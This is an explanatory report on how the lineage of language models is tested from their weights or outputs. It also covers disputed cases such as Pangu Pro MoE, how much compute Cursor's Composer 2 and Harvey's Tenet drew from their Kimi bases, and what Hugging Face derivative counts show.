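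Upstage's earlier model SOLAR-10.7B is a known example of inherited layers. The company openly built it from Mistral-7B, and Zhang and Goldstein worked out from the weights alone that it was made by stacking the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B, followed by its last 24.

REEF, one of the better methods that Sionic AI recommended, has a similar weakness. It feeds the same inputs to both models, records the numbers inside each, and uses a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the two models' patterns of similarity among the inputs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that unrelated models can score 0.976 on CKA with 200 inputs, the number REEF uses, and 8,192 numbers per input. With so many more numbers per input than inputs, random points all lie about equally far apart, so two unrelated models appear similar. For random data, the expected score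 is about d/(d + n), where d is the count of numbers per input and n is the number of inputs. Here that is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. A corrected version of CKA removes the bias.

### Tests with error rates

As the Korean case shows, a raw similarity score needs a standard for comparison. Formal tests provide one by calculating a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would produce a result at least as strong by chance.

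Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models started from independent random weights. Their method takes one layer from each model and pairs every unit in the first with its most similar counterpart in the second. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If they are unrelated, the pairing should be a random shuffle, because the units started out interchangeable and ordinary training treats them all alike. The researchers calculate the rank correlation between the pairing and the original order, and convert it to a p-value. They then combine the p-values from all L layers:

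X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

For unrelated models, X follows a known distribution (chi-squared with 2L degrees of freedom), which gives one p-value for the whole model.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 21 public models with the architecture of the 7-billion-weight Llama, which make 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs. In the results they tabulate, p-values are below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for related pairs and range from 0.16 to 0.88 for unrelated ones. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model made by continuing Llama 2's pretraining on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

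This version requires both models to have the same architecture, and a developer can defeat it by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that uses the two expanded copies of a token's numbers in SwiGLU. Any shuffle that preserves the output must reorder both copies in the same way, so the test matches the two models' units using each copy separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It works on models of different shapes, and it still detected descent after they retrained any one of a model's 32 SwiGLU blocks from scratch. It does not give exact p-values, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be.

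Zhang and Goldstein's method can work from a single table, the one that turns tokens into numbers. They take the tokens that both vocabularies contain and calculate the rotation that best maps one model's numbers onto the other's. For related models, that rotation is close to no rotation at all, possibly after some reordering. They measure how close with the trace, c, which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal of the rotation's table. An unrelated pair gives a random rotation, whose trace is typically about 1 however large the model is. No rotation gives a trace of n, the length of each token's list. The p-value is roughly

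p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

where the factor n! allows for the search over every possible reordering.

Researchers tested the method on a follower that had changed its vocabulary. They discarded the token table of Qwen2.5-0.5B and continued pretraining with a different tokenizer. For this model n is 896, so the trace must exceed about 102 to count as evidence. The trace was 94.5 after 1.64 billion tokens, which was inconclusive, and 325.9 after 12 billion tokens, for a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The new table had to work with the inherited layers, so training brought it into alignment with the old one. On LeaFBench, a standard benchmark for such tests, the method made no errors.

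Weight tests cannot be run on a model offered only as an online service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares outputs instead. It sends the suspect model random prompts and counts how often its next token matches the candidate parent's. Because any two language models agree some of the time, the test repeats the count with unrelated control models. It names a parent only if the parent's agreement is significantly higher than every control's. On more than 600 Hugging Face models, with 3,000 prompts each, 90–95% of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real links.

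The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four controls, picked at random, about 55% of the reported links were real in a set of general-purpose models, and less than 10% in a more varied set. Similar training data can also make unrelated models agree. Using more prompts identified more true descendants but also produced more of these false matches. The largest models they tested had 4 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of Solar Open.

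A provenance test can also return several candidates. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) removes significantly similar models one at a time until no such models remain, and returns a set that contains all true relatives with a chosen probability.

Most of these tests find a relationship without identifying the parent. Zhu and colleagues cannot tell whether one model is a fine-tune of the other or both descend from a third, and Zhang and Goldstein report the same difficulty. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, try to verify a specific parent. They construct a third model from the parent's weights θ_P, the child's weights θ_C and the random weights θ₀ from which the parent started:

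θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

Shang and colleagues compare the parent and child with a third model, which is meant to represent what fine-tuning changed. They give all three the same inputs and check whether the responses of the child and the third model add up to the parent's. The method is also designed to catch false claims, such as a developer passing off a model's grandparent as its parent. But the researchers call the match a necessary condition, so a pass alone does not prove descent. The owner also has to supply the starting weights, which developers rarely publish.

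### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights that it had trained on its own Ascend chips. Within days a group called Honest AGI posted an analysis on GitHub arguing that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's method. For each layer, the group calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four tables used in attention. This gives four curves showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. The group then correlates one model's curves with the other's.

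The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also checked some known descendants, including the mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba upcycled from its own 1.8-billion-weight model, and found closely matching curves.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab said it had trained the model from scratch and had not continued training another developer's model. The lab acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had properly licensed and marked. By then the GitHub analysis had been deleted.

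The correlation is a good reason for suspicion, but it is much weaker evidence than a match between units. It reduces billions of weights to one number per table per layer. With 50 independent layers, correlations would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the spread is larger for smooth curves because their values are not independent. Yoon and colleagues' figures show correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which includes models that Alibaba trained separately.

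Later tests of the method gave mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein report that it was 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tried it on a wider collection of more than 110 model pairs. The method gave high scores to models with a shared base, but it could not cleanly separate independently trained models from models of different sizes in the same series. A high score can therefore reflect either similar training methods or inherited weights.

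Yoon and colleagues also went beyond their evidence in suggesting that Huawei's staff probably knew of the misconduct and had fabricated parts of their technical report. Their only evidence for this was the similarity itself.

Whether Pangu Pro MoE descends from Qwen remains an open question. Zhang and Goldstein included it in a comparison of 25 models and listed it under "models of unclear origin". Because the weights of both models are public, other researchers can run the stronger tests. Huawei could also publish copies saved early in training, as Baichuan promised to do. An early copy that already resembled Qwen would point to descent.

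### Shared data, distillation and long training

Weight tests detect only a common starting point. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same data from different random starting weights, and their tests correctly identified the models as unrelated. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights) and two datasets, and only the models with the same seed matched. A weight test therefore should not link developers merely because they use the same public data or copy a published design, but it also cannot show that a follower used a leader's data. Two developers who happened to use the same seed, software and table sizes could test as related even if neither had copied the other's trained weights.

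Weight tests also fail to detect distillation, because it copies no weights. A weight test on one of DeepSeek's small distilled models would link it to its Qwen or Llama base but not to R1. Output tests might detect some of the resemblance to R1, but they could not easily distinguish it from the effect of training on similar data.

Zhang and Goldstein report that the signal remained very strong even after trillions of additional tokens of training with AdamW, a very common training algorithm. They explain that rotating all of a model's internal numbers consistently leaves its output unchanged, so training does not push the weights in that direction and the original orientation survives. This argument is exact only for some training algorithms, and AdamW is not one of them. Deliberate disguise is a bigger worry, since they concede that some combinations of transformations might evade their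 method.

A positive result also cannot show how much the follower gained, because a weekend fine-tune of Qwen would test as a descendant just as clearly as a model that had gone through extensive further training. Yoon and colleagues cite Huawei's figure of 13 trillion training tokens for Pangu Pro MoE, more than four times what 01.AI used for Yi-34B. If Huawei did start from Qwen and then trained on that much text, the model would be a derivative, but Huawei would still have paid for a very large pretraining run.

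## What a released base saves a follower in compute and time

Accounts of training can show how much work a follower added to its base, which tests of its weights cannot. One of the most detailed accounts concerns Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor released on 19 March 2026. Cursor makes a code editor in which AI agents write and change software. It built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and did not say so at first.

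### How the base came to light

Cursor's launch post described Composer 2 as "frontier-level" at coding and did not mention Kimi. VentureBeat reports that a developer who posts as Fynn identified Kimi as the base within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program on a local computer, read the outgoing request and found the model's identifier in it. Cursor keeps Composer's weights private, so outsiders could not compare them with Kimi's.

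Moonshot congratulated Cursor the next day in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. The post said Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others, under an authorised commercial partnership. So Cursor had permission to use the model but had failed to disclose it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger calling it "a miss" not to have named the base from the start.

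When Cursor released the first Composer in October 2025, someone asked Cursor researcher Sasha Rush whether the model was a fine-tune of an open one. Rush replied that the company's main focus was reinforcement learning (Willison, 2025).

### What Cursor added

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why the company chose Kimi K2.5 as its base, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are used for any one token. Cursor compared candidates on how well they predicted its own code, their knowledge of programming, how well they kept track of changing information, and how efficiently they would run.

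Cursor then continued the model's pretraining on a large body of text that was mostly code. This had three phases:

1. Most of the compute went into training on sequences of about 32,000 tokens.
2. A shorter phase extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens, so that the model could handle large projects.
3. A brief round of supervised training used examples of particular coding tasks.

Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task several times inside an isolated copy of a software project, using the same tools it would have in Cursor's product. Cursor rewarded correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice, and the algorithm adjusted all of the model's weights to favour the better attempts. Cursor never trained on the same task twice.

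| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, self-reported | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

CursorBench uses tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers, SWE-bench Multilingual uses bug fixes in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench uses jobs done by typing commands. Composer 2's gain over its base is largest on CursorBench, where it also had the advantage of training with the same tools. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain is 8.6 points if Cursor ran Kimi fairly and 0.7 if Moonshot's figure is correct. The technical report describes the two models as similar on that test. Cursor's training clearly made the model a better agent for Cursor's product, but the evidence that it made the model better at programming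 in general is weaker.

Cursor also tested whether continued pretraining was worth the compute. It took three copies of a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights, and gave each a different amount of continued pretraining. All three then had the same short round of supervised training and the same reinforcement learning run. The better a copy predicted code before reinforcement learning, the higher the reward it reached after a fixed number of steps. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, summarises the finding as better base knowledge "reliably translating into a better agent".

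That is a strong conclusion to draw from three data points on one small model, and the experiment did not test whether using the same compute for more reinforcement learning would have helped more. The conclusion does fit the history of Cursor's models. Cursor says it scaled reinforcement learning more than twentyfold between Composer 1 and Composer 1.5, and the CursorBench score rose from 38.0 to 44.2. The next version added continued pretraining and gained 17.1 points. Other things also changed between those versions, possibly including the base. If the pattern is real, a follower with a poor base cannot fully make up for it with reinforcement learning, so the quality of the base matters as well as its cost.

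### How much of the compute came from the base

According to eWeek, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said after the disclosure that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, with the rest coming from Cursor's own training. *Cursor's new coding model rides on Kimi K2.5*, a later article on a small news site, instead reports the figure as a quarter of the pretraining.

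The first version is more likely to be right. The main text of the technical report gives no share, but Cursor published a similar figure for the successor model, Composer 2.5. According to Cursor, 85% of that model's compute "goes into additional training and RL", so the count includes reinforcement learning. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads the accompanying chart as giving 7.5% each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. If so, Moonshot had built its base in two steps, and Cursor received the results of both.

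The difference between the two versions turns out to matter little. Call the compute that went into the base B and the compute the follower added F. The base's share of the total is

s = B / (B + F)

A follower that could not download the base, and wanted to end up in the same place, would have to supply B as well as F. Compared with what it actually spent, that is

(B + F) / F = 1 / (1 − s)

If the base accounted for a quarter of the total compute, Cursor would have needed a third more compute than it used to train the model without it. At 15%, the share for Composer 2.5, it would have needed 18% more. If Robinson had meant a quarter of the pretraining, Cursor's continued pretraining alone would have used three times the base's compute, and reinforcement learning would have added more. The base's share of the total would then be below a quarter, and Cursor would have needed less than a third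 more compute. An error in "about a quarter" does not change the estimate much either, since a true share of 30% would mean 43% more.

These are still the company's own figures, released while customers were asking what they were paying for. Robinson's statement also leaves unclear whether the compute includes the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, which can be a large part of the total. Moonshot, which had no obvious reason to play down its own contribution, did describe Cursor's reinforcement learning as "high-compute" in its post.

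The multiple, which is total compute divided by the follower's own, is 2 when the base supplies half the compute, 10 at 90%, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. Cheap fine-tunes are at the high end of this range. The standard example is Alpaca, the Stanford model of March 2023 that inspired the name of the Chinese Alpaca models. Its developers spent less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write the training examples. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama in three hours on eight A100 chips, or 24 GPU-hours, which by their estimate cost less than $100. Meta had reported using 82,432 GPU-hours on the same kind of chip to pretrain that Llama, so without the released weights the Stanford group would have needed about 3,400 times as much compute.

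The accounts for Olmo 3 give a result in the middle of the range. Olmo 3's developers made both the base and its later versions, but the same calculation shows what an outsider would have saved by starting from the 32-billion-weight base.

| Model | Share of final compute from the base | Compute needed without the base, relative to the follower's own | Follower's compute relative to the base's |
|---|---|---|---|
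| Alpaca | 99.97% | about 3,400 times | 0.03% |
| Olmo 3 chat model | 99.4% | 158 times | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3 reasoning model | 92% | 12.6 times | 8.6% |
| Composer 2 | about 25% | 1.33 times | 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 1.18 times | 570% |

"Built on Kimi" and "built on Llama" can mean very different amounts of help, and the difference has little to do with how good the follower's product is.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2 but was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks (problems that Cursor generated from real code projects). The two percentages imply that Cursor used nearly twice as much of its own compute on the newer model. Composer 2.5 scored higher than Composer 2 by 6.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, 7.6 on Terminal-Bench and 11 on a harder version of CursorBench. Cursor would have made the same gains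 even if Moonshot had stopped releasing models after K2.5 or had deleted K2.5 from the internet.

### Harvey's Tenet

Most companies that adapt an open model do not have Cursor's budget. Harvey, an American company that sells AI tools to law firms, is probably closer to the typical well-funded follower. In August 2026 it introduced Tenet, a research preview built with Fireworks AI on Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes the training in unusual detail. Harvey skipped continued pretraining and trained a rank-64 low-rank adaptation by reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal jobs. For each job, the model received a short request from a fictional partner and a folder of documents, and had to write the memo or mark up the contract. The older Kimi K2.6 graded each result against an average of about 50 criteria.

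The job took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips. If the chips were busy throughout, that is roughly 220,000 GPU-hours, about 9,000 times what Alpaca took, though both are called fine-tuning.

Harvey's main test is its own Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a task passes only if the work meets every criterion. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet passed 19.7% of the tasks held back from training, against 10.8% for the unmodified Kimi K3, at nearly the same cost per task ($5.92 against $5.62). On a companion set of 50 contract tasks, Tenet scored 11.3% against 9.3%, a difference equivalent to one task.

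The raw gain is larger on an outside test, the corporate law part of APEX Agents, where Kimi K3 scored 58.8% and Tenet 74.0%, but the two models ran in different software. According to Harvey's appendix, Kimi K3 scores 67.5% in Harvey's set-up without any further training. The software around the model therefore accounts for more than half of the 15-point gain, and the training for the other 6.5 points. Scores on the legal benchmark are just as sensitive to the set-up. Moonshot's Kimi site cites an independent run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which the plain Kimi K3 passed 26.7% of tasks, more than Tenet did in Harvey's test. Scores from different set-ups are not comparable, and Harvey's comparison took the base score from another tester, Vals, whose version of the test differs slightly from Harvey's.

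Tenet's training probably did help, but by less than the headline "almost twice as many" suggests. Nearly all of what Tenet can do came from Kimi K3, the released model Harvey started with. Harvey does not say how much compute went into Kimi K3, so the base's exact share of the total can't be calculated. If Kimi K3 took only as much as the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base, about 1.12 million GPU-hours, the base's share would be 84%, and training from scratch would have taken Harvey about six times the compute it used. Both figures are lower bounds, because Kimi K3 is a very large mixture-of-experts model and surely took far more compute than Olmo 3.

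### The European Commission's one-third mark

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result, with a provider's duties, only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold for this: the change uses about a third of the compute used to train the original model, as The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* explains.

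The follower's compute, F, must exceed a third of the base's compute, B. Equivalently, the base must supply less than three quarters of the total, so that the follower would have needed less than four times its own compute to do without it. On Cursor's figures, Composer 2 used nine times the threshold and Composer 2.5 seventeen times. Even a reasoning model made from the Olmo 3 base, at 8.6%, would fall well short.

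The Next Web judges that Tenet "almost certainly falls well below" the threshold of a third of Kimi K3's training compute, and the GPU-hours support this. Harvey's 220,000 hours would be at least a third only if Kimi K3 had taken 660,000 or fewer, which is less than the Olmo 3 base needed. Most of the provider's obligations therefore stay with Moonshot, and a European law firm using Tenet has to rely on documentation that originates with Moonshot in Beijing.

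The mark is a sensible way to decide who should write the paperwork, but a poor measure of dependence. Cursor passes it easily, yet as of March 2026 it had never pretrained a model of this size, and it could not have made Composer 2 when it did without another developer's base.

### What the ratio leaves out

A follower without a released base would lose several things besides B. If B were the only loss, Cursor could have replaced Kimi K2.5 by running its chips for a third longer.

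Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that most compute at AI companies goes into experiments, even at MiniMax and Zhipu, which can borrow published methods from richer rivals. Counting experiments does not necessarily raise the base's share of compute. In Olmo 3's development, experiments and failed runs took 82% of compute overall and 91% in post-training. At those rates, Composer 2's base would take about 5.6 units of compute instead of one, and Cursor's own work would take 33 instead of three, so the base's share would fall from 25% to 14%. This estimate is rough because it treats Cursor's continued pretraining as post-training. It also assumes that a newcomer to pretraining would fail as rarely as a team that does it regularly, which seems optimistic.

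A released base also reduces the need for people who can pretrain a model from scratch, because its developer has already made the initial decisions about data, architecture and training settings. Composer 2 involved Cursor's first continued pretraining run. 01.AI had a team that could pretrain from scratch, and gave it up.

Cursor and Harvey have plenty of the data that post-training needs. Cursor has records of developers working with its agents, and Harvey paid legal experts for examples and reviews. Neither kind of data can replace the trillions of tokens of filtered general text used to train a base. A lawyer's annotated memos are valuable partly because the model has already learned English and the meaning of terms like "contract".

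A GPU-hour of reinforcement learning is also easier to get than a GPU-hour of pretraining. Pretraining usually needs thousands of chips with very fast connections in one place, while much of reinforcement learning consists of the model attempting tasks, which separate machines can do in parallel. Cursor ran these attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each training step, it sent the clusters only the changes to the weights, which compressed to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. A company might be able to rent three GPU-hours on scattered machines even when it can't get one on a pretraining cluster.

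Having fewer chips also makes pretraining slower. Harvey's 150 chips would have needed about ten months to pretrain a model the size of the Olmo 3 base, ignoring differences between chip types, before the two months of legal training could begin. Stronger models would have appeared in the meantime. Cursor seems to have wanted speed too. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes a deliberate choice to start from an open base so that users would have a useful model quickly.

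A follower without Kimi K2.5 could download another open-weight model, but the sum is calculated as if it would have to pretrain a replacement. In Cursor's own tests, GLM-5, an open-weight model from Zhipu, beat Kimi K2.5 on all three benchmarks, scoring 42.7 against 36.0 on CursorBench. Cursor preferred Kimi for other reasons, including how efficiently it runs. Harvey adapts models from three Chinese developers. It built Tenet on a Moonshot model, a tool for extracting data from documents on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and a tool for searching a firm's past work on Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

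Cursor and Harvey would therefore lose little, perhaps a few months of tuning, if one leader stopped releasing open weights. If all the leaders stopped, the multiples in the table would start to apply, along with everything they omit.

### From Kimi to a base of its own

Cursor has since gained access to compute that most followers cannot get. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceX, which by then owned Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and its Colossus data centres. Cursor wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". When it launched Composer 2.5, it said it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, as the AI division is now called, using ten times more total compute.

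If that last figure is relative to Composer 2.5, where the Kimi base accounted for 15% of the compute, then the base's compute equals only about 1.5% of the new model's. By then, downloading a free base saved a trivial amount of compute for a company with access to Colossus.

The joint model, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Press accounts disagree about how many GPUs it was trained on. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. The Chinese outlet 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told a conference in June that the model had 1.5 trillion weights and trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. Cursor's *Grok 4.6* states that the next version has the "same base as Grok 4.5, pretrained from scratch". The two companies moved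 to a new, larger base for Grok 4.7.

The release came only about three months after the partnership, but this is weak evidence that a follower can escape dependence quickly. Cursor's announcements do not give the date pretraining began or the share of it done by SpaceXAI's existing team, which had already built several generations of Grok. Cursor's contribution included trillions of tokens of data from its product, according to its *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Its partner supplied the chips, and SpaceX later bought Cursor. Harvey would need a similar backer to do the same.

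Cursor continues to use Kimi. It still sells Composer 2.5 as the cheaper, faster choice for everyday coding and has promised more models of that size, although it has also told Congress about phasing out Chinese models.

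## What counts of derivative models on Hugging Face show

Cursor and Harvey published accounts of their training, but most followers publish little or nothing about theirs. To find out what followers as a group build on, researchers count models on Hugging Face, where uploaders can name the model theirs was built from. These counts show that the main supplier of base models changed twice in little more than two years, from Mistral to Meta and then to Alibaba. The counts are much weaker evidence of how good the followers' models are.

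### How a model comes to count as a derivative

An uploader names a model's parent in a tag called base_model. The tag can also record whether the new model is a fine-tune, a quantized copy, a merge or an adapter, such as the small file that low-rank adaptation produces. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. The tree for IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 147 members. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct children, 13 of them quantized copies and five of them fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have children, and the rest of the tree descends from those two.

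Many models have no tag naming their parent model. For *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026. Where a tag was missing, they searched other fields, such as the setting that specifies which base model an adapter loads. They found a parent for 750,495 models, or 29%. The other 71% include original models and derivatives whose uploaders named no parent, and the records don't show which are which.

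Some recorded links are also misleading. Wei and colleagues' data list Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B as a merge of a Google image model and a Qwen language model, but Nvidia connected the two rather than merging them because they have different shapes. None of these studies checked the tags against the weights with a test like Zhu and colleagues'.

### Two changes of supplier

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most careful count of what language-model developers build on. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and leave out other kinds, such as image generators. They count a derivative only if its tag names one of the tracked models and the derivative has had more than five downloads. They include adapters but exclude copies converted to formats such as GGUF and MLX, which people use to run models on their own computers, because uploaders produce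 these copies in large numbers for small, popular models.

Lambert and Brand divide each month's new derivatives according to who supplied the base model. The American figure in the table is what remains after subtracting the figures for the other two regions.

| Supplier of the base | Earlier share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57% (December 2023, its peak) | 4% at most |
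| Meta | 25% (November 2023), 44% (August 2024, its peak) | 11% |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 1% (January 2024) | 69% |
| All European developers | 58% (January 2024, their peak) | 4% |
| All Chinese developers | 10% (November 2023) | 70% |
| All American developers | – | about 26% |

Qwen accounts for nearly all of the Chinese share, so followers on Hugging Face depend on one company much more than on other Chinese developers. If the two percentages have the same denominator, those other developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, together supplied the base models for about 1% of new derivatives.

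The February figure probably overstates Qwen's usual share, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month and new releases attract a burst of activity. Lambert and Brand describe a steadier pattern from May 2025 onwards, with Qwen's share at 40% or more and growing slowly. Meta and Google each kept about 10%, although neither released much in that time.

The start of Qwen's lead is also uncertain. Lambert and Brand write that Qwen became the main choice as early as June 2024, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam that got through their filter. A spammer can easily download a model six times. Meta peaked two months later, and Lambert and Brand themselves say it led in the second half of 2024. Qwen's lasting lead must have begun after Qwen2.5 appeared in September 2024.

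The counting rules omit some real followers. A fine-tune of someone else's fine-tune is not counted if its tag names only the intermediate model. The list of Chinese developers also leaves out 01.AI and Baichuan, so descendants of Yi-34B apparently do not count towards China's share in 2023.

These shares suggest that followers change suppliers easily. Mistral's share of new derivatives fell from more than half to a few percent in about two years, even though its older models remained available. But the shift came when someone released a better or more convenient family of models, and the shares cannot show what followers would have done without an alternative. A falling share also doesn't mean that followers left, because the number of models grew so quickly that a supplier could lose share while gaining derivatives. The people building on Qwen in 2026 may mostly be newcomers who never used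 Mistral.

### Downloads

Downloads shifted the same way somewhat later. Lambert and Brand find that Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025 and reached 942 million by March 2026, compared with Llama's 476 million. The Chinese models they track had 1.15 billion downloads in total, the American ones 723 million and the European ones 163 million. Chinese models also came to account for most of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models.

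About three quarters of these downloads went to models with fewer than 10 billion weights. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, as many as all the tracked models of Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Qwen leads overall, but DeepSeek had 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion weights.

To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand calculate a relative score:

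score = D / C

A model's adoption score is its downloads a given number of days after release, divided by the tenth-highest total at the same age among leading models of similar size. Several American models have very high scores. OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion weights scored about 20 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, of the same size, scored 11 after 60. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after 90 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. A follower that wanted a large American base model in early 2026 could find one that many others were already using.

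A download is only a request for a model's files. An automated test that downloads a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds one. Longpre and colleagues try to correct for this by counting one download per user per day and, for some analyses, including only models less than a year old. One reason for the age limit is that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, automatically downloads an old Meta model for its own tests.

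They also had to decide whether to credit a derivative's downloads to the account that uploaded it or to the base model. Among models created in the year to August 2025, 16.4% of downloads went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models for a desktop program, and only 4.6% to Alibaba's own Qwen account. In some of their analyses they therefore credit the base model, because otherwise a leader's influence can look several times smaller than it is.

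### Why Alibaba's count is twice Hugging Face's

Hugging Face's own counts have fewer exclusions. Its August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes at length, gives 151,448 derivatives of Qwen. That is 2.6 times the number for all of Meta's models and 4.7 times the number for Llama, which implies about 58,000 for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. Google had 82,506 derivatives. The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized copies and versions ready for fine-tuning, many made from Qwen. Models that name Unsloth's copy as their parent seem to count towards Unsloth, so the Qwen figure is probably too low.

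Alibaba claimed a much higher figure, more than 300,000 derivatives, in an emailed statement reported by Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compared the two figures and found that Alibaba's number for downloads was also higher, with 3 billion claimed by the company and 2.045 billion recorded by Hugging Face for 2026.

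Part of the difference comes from other sites. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's numbers leave out platforms such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. The definition of a derivative probably matters more. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. Applying the ratio between those totals, about 1.77, to the August count gives roughly 268,000, which would close most of the gap with Alibaba's figure without counting any other platform. KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* was already using the larger total in January. This explanation is a guess, because Alibaba's statement, as Rai reports it, does not explain how the company counted.

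The lower figure is better for comparisons because Hugging Face also counted Meta's and Google's derivatives. Qwen is well ahead by either figure.

Qwen gained 180 to 210 new derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese report on Hugging Face's latest survey, puts the total number of Qwen derivatives above 170,000 at the start of December, consistent with roughly the same pace. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million public models in those seven months, or about 2,500 a day. New Qwen derivatives were therefore about 8% of new models of every kind, including those without a recorded parent. Lambert and Brand's 69% is a share of only the derivatives of leading language models.

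### What passes from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues used methods from evolutionary biology to study how models change from one generation to the next. They treated each model's labels, such as its licence, languages and intended task, as its genes, and measured how much the wording overlapped between relatives. Members of a family were more alike than models picked at random, but two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. If labels changed at random, the parent should be the closer match, so followers tend to change the same labels in the same direction.

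Among 320,065 parent–child pairs, 15% had different licences, and the changes ran mainly from restrictive terms towards permissive ones. For instance, children of models under Google's Gemma licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which drop Gemma's restrictions on use. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness outweighs fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain the changes, since about 30% of derivative models have descriptions whose wording indicates that software wrote them.

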